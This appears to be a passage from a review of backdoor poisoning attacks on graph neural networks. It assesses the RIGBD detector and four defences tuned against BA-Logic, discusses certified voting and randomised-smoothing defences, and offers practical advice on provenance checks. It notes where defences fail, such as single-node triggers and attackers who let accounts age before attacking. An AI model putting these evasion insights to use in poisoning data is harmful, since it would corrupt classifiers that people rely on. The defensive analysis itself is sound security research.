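The published formula for RIGBD's detection model implies that it should miss some triggers, but test results conflict with this. In the earlier ring of papers, T contains the word "neuron" 12 times and has an edge only to A. Without self-links, the first layer moves T's count to A and gives T a value taken from A. In the second layer, A collects values from B, D and T, none of which contains T's count. Under this formula, a trigger node's features can reach its host only through another node, so the edges inside the trigger determine how much RIGBD can detect. If BA-Logic's triggers have fewer internal edges than UGBA-C's, RIGBD would miss more of them. But Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested single-node triggers, which have no internal edges, and RIGBD found 84% to 99% of the hosts. Either their code differs from the formula, or the model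 responds to something other than the trigger's features.

RIGBD's success against the older attacks is also puzzling. On Pubmed, it lowered the ASR of random subgraphs from 22.18% to 0.00%, but a model with about 86% accuracy on three classes should assign at least a few nodes to the target class by mistake. Step 4 could explain the zero, because it may teach the model to treat the trigger as evidence against the target class. With clean labels, the flagged hosts really belong to the target class, so the model may instead learn to avoid that class altogether. Its ASR would then be zero, but it would also misclassify ordinary members of the class. On Arxiv, which has 40 classes, this might hardly lower overall accuracy.

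Zhang and colleagues report only the ASR under RIGBD, so readers cannot tell whether this happened. GNNGuard has no such step, yet the ASR under it was also 0.00% for random subgraphs on Pubmed, so the way they counted successes may partly explain these results. Four more figures would answer most of these questions: the share of hosts RIGBD flagged, the target class it predicted, the new model's accuracy on that class, and the ASR on a model trained without poisoned nodes.

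### Four defences designed for BA-Logic

Zhang and colleagues also designed four defences of their own, which try to stop a model from relying too much on a few nodes:

- Explainability regularisation adds a penalty during training when one neighbour dominates a prediction.
- Gradient masking first trains a model, finds nodes whose predictions depend heavily on one neighbour, and removes the suspicious edges before training again.
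- Collaborative defence trains several models with different settings and data splits, then combines their predictions.
- Sampling and masking temporarily hides important edges during training and penalises the model if its predictions change a lot.

The table shows BA-Logic's ASR, followed by the clean accuracy under attack. The last row gives the range of clean accuracy with the same defences but no attack.

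| Defence | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability regularisation | 89.05% / 71.85% | 89.52% / 67.22% | 79.40% / 41.27% | 80.06% / 61.83% |
| Gradient masking | 95.32% / 72.31% | 88.07% / 66.48% | 84.78% / 39.84% | 92.36% / 60.97% |
| Collaborative defence | 90.47% / 70.02% | 83.28% / 69.01% | 92.29% / 40.52% | 85.38% / 62.34% |
| Sampling and masking | 79.56% / 75.69% | 86.42% / 66.23% | 85.91% / 39.26% | 81.09% / 60.46% |
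| Clean accuracy without attack | 84.1% | 86.3–86.5% | 46.0–46.2% | 66.2–66.5% |

The ASR remained between 79% and 95%, and clean accuracy fell by 4 to 20 points. The loss is strange because neither the attack nor the defences alone lowered accuracy much. It could also warn victims, who would have good reason to inspect their data if accuracy on Pubmed fell by almost 20 points after they switched on one of these defences.

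The defences sometimes made other attacks more successful. ECGBA's ASR against a GCN on Pubmed rose from 37.46% without a defence to 52–56% with one. Zhang and colleagues, who tuned all four defences against BA-Logic, also designed the attack, and a high ASR supports their paper's main claim. Four plausible defences failed in their tests, but a team trying to defeat BA-Logic might find a better one.

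### Guarantees that don't depend on labels

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a prediction. Suppose a defender divides a training set of molecules into 51 groups by a rule the attacker can't influence, trains one model on each group, and takes a majority vote. A new molecule gets 40 votes for "mutagenic" and 11 for "harmless". Each poisoned training graph can affect only one model, so 14 poisoned graphs can change at most 14 votes. That would leave 26 votes against 25, and "mutagenic" would still win. The proof holds whether the attacker changed the labels, the graphs or both.

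The guarantee is only that the poisoning didn't change the result, so it doesn't help if the trigger also fools clean models. Each model is trained on only a small part of the data, so it will usually be less accurate. In node classification, a poisoned node can affect several groups through its edges unless the defender cuts the edges between groups. A limit of 14 is also far below the 100 to 200 hosts in most of BA-Logic's tests.

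Randomised smoothing takes a vote over the model's predictions on copies of the graph with randomly deleted edges, and can certify predictions against a limited number of edge changes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested the method against GTA with false labels, but without the certificate. On Cora, it lowered the ASR from 98.98% to 53.14% and clean accuracy from 82.58% to 73.33%. Deleting 80% of the edges lowered the ASR further, to 34.32%, and clean accuracy to 65.56%. They note that certified defences often perform worse in practice than defences without a proof, because real data rarely meets the proof's assumptions.

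### What a practitioner can do now

Knowing where the data comes from is the most reliable measure. A label check doesn't show who added a node, when its features changed or which supplier provided a molecule. A defender who has this information can retrain the model, leaving out one source at a time, and see whether suspicious predictions change. Saved copies of earlier features are especially useful against both versions of CGBA, because deleting edges doesn't remove a trigger from a node's own features.

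On social and payment networks, newly attached nodes deserve the most attention. A platform can leave new accounts out of training until they have some history. It can also classify each important case twice, with and without recently added neighbours, and send the case to a human reviewer if the results differ. This check should work even when the training labels are correct, because the node under attack belongs to another class and removing the trigger should return it to that class, just as in a label-flipping attack. The check should reduce accuracy less than deleting edges at random, though an attacker can evade it by letting accounts age first.

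Defenders can also benefit from keeping a small set of data from a trusted source, separate from anything outsiders can edit. They can use it to measure accuracy for each class, which may reveal damage that doesn't show in overall accuracy. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) describes a way to repair a model that seems to have a backdoor, using a small amount of clean data, for both node and graph classification. Before relying on any defence, defenders should plant a harmless clean-label trigger in a copy of their own data and test whether the defence removes it.
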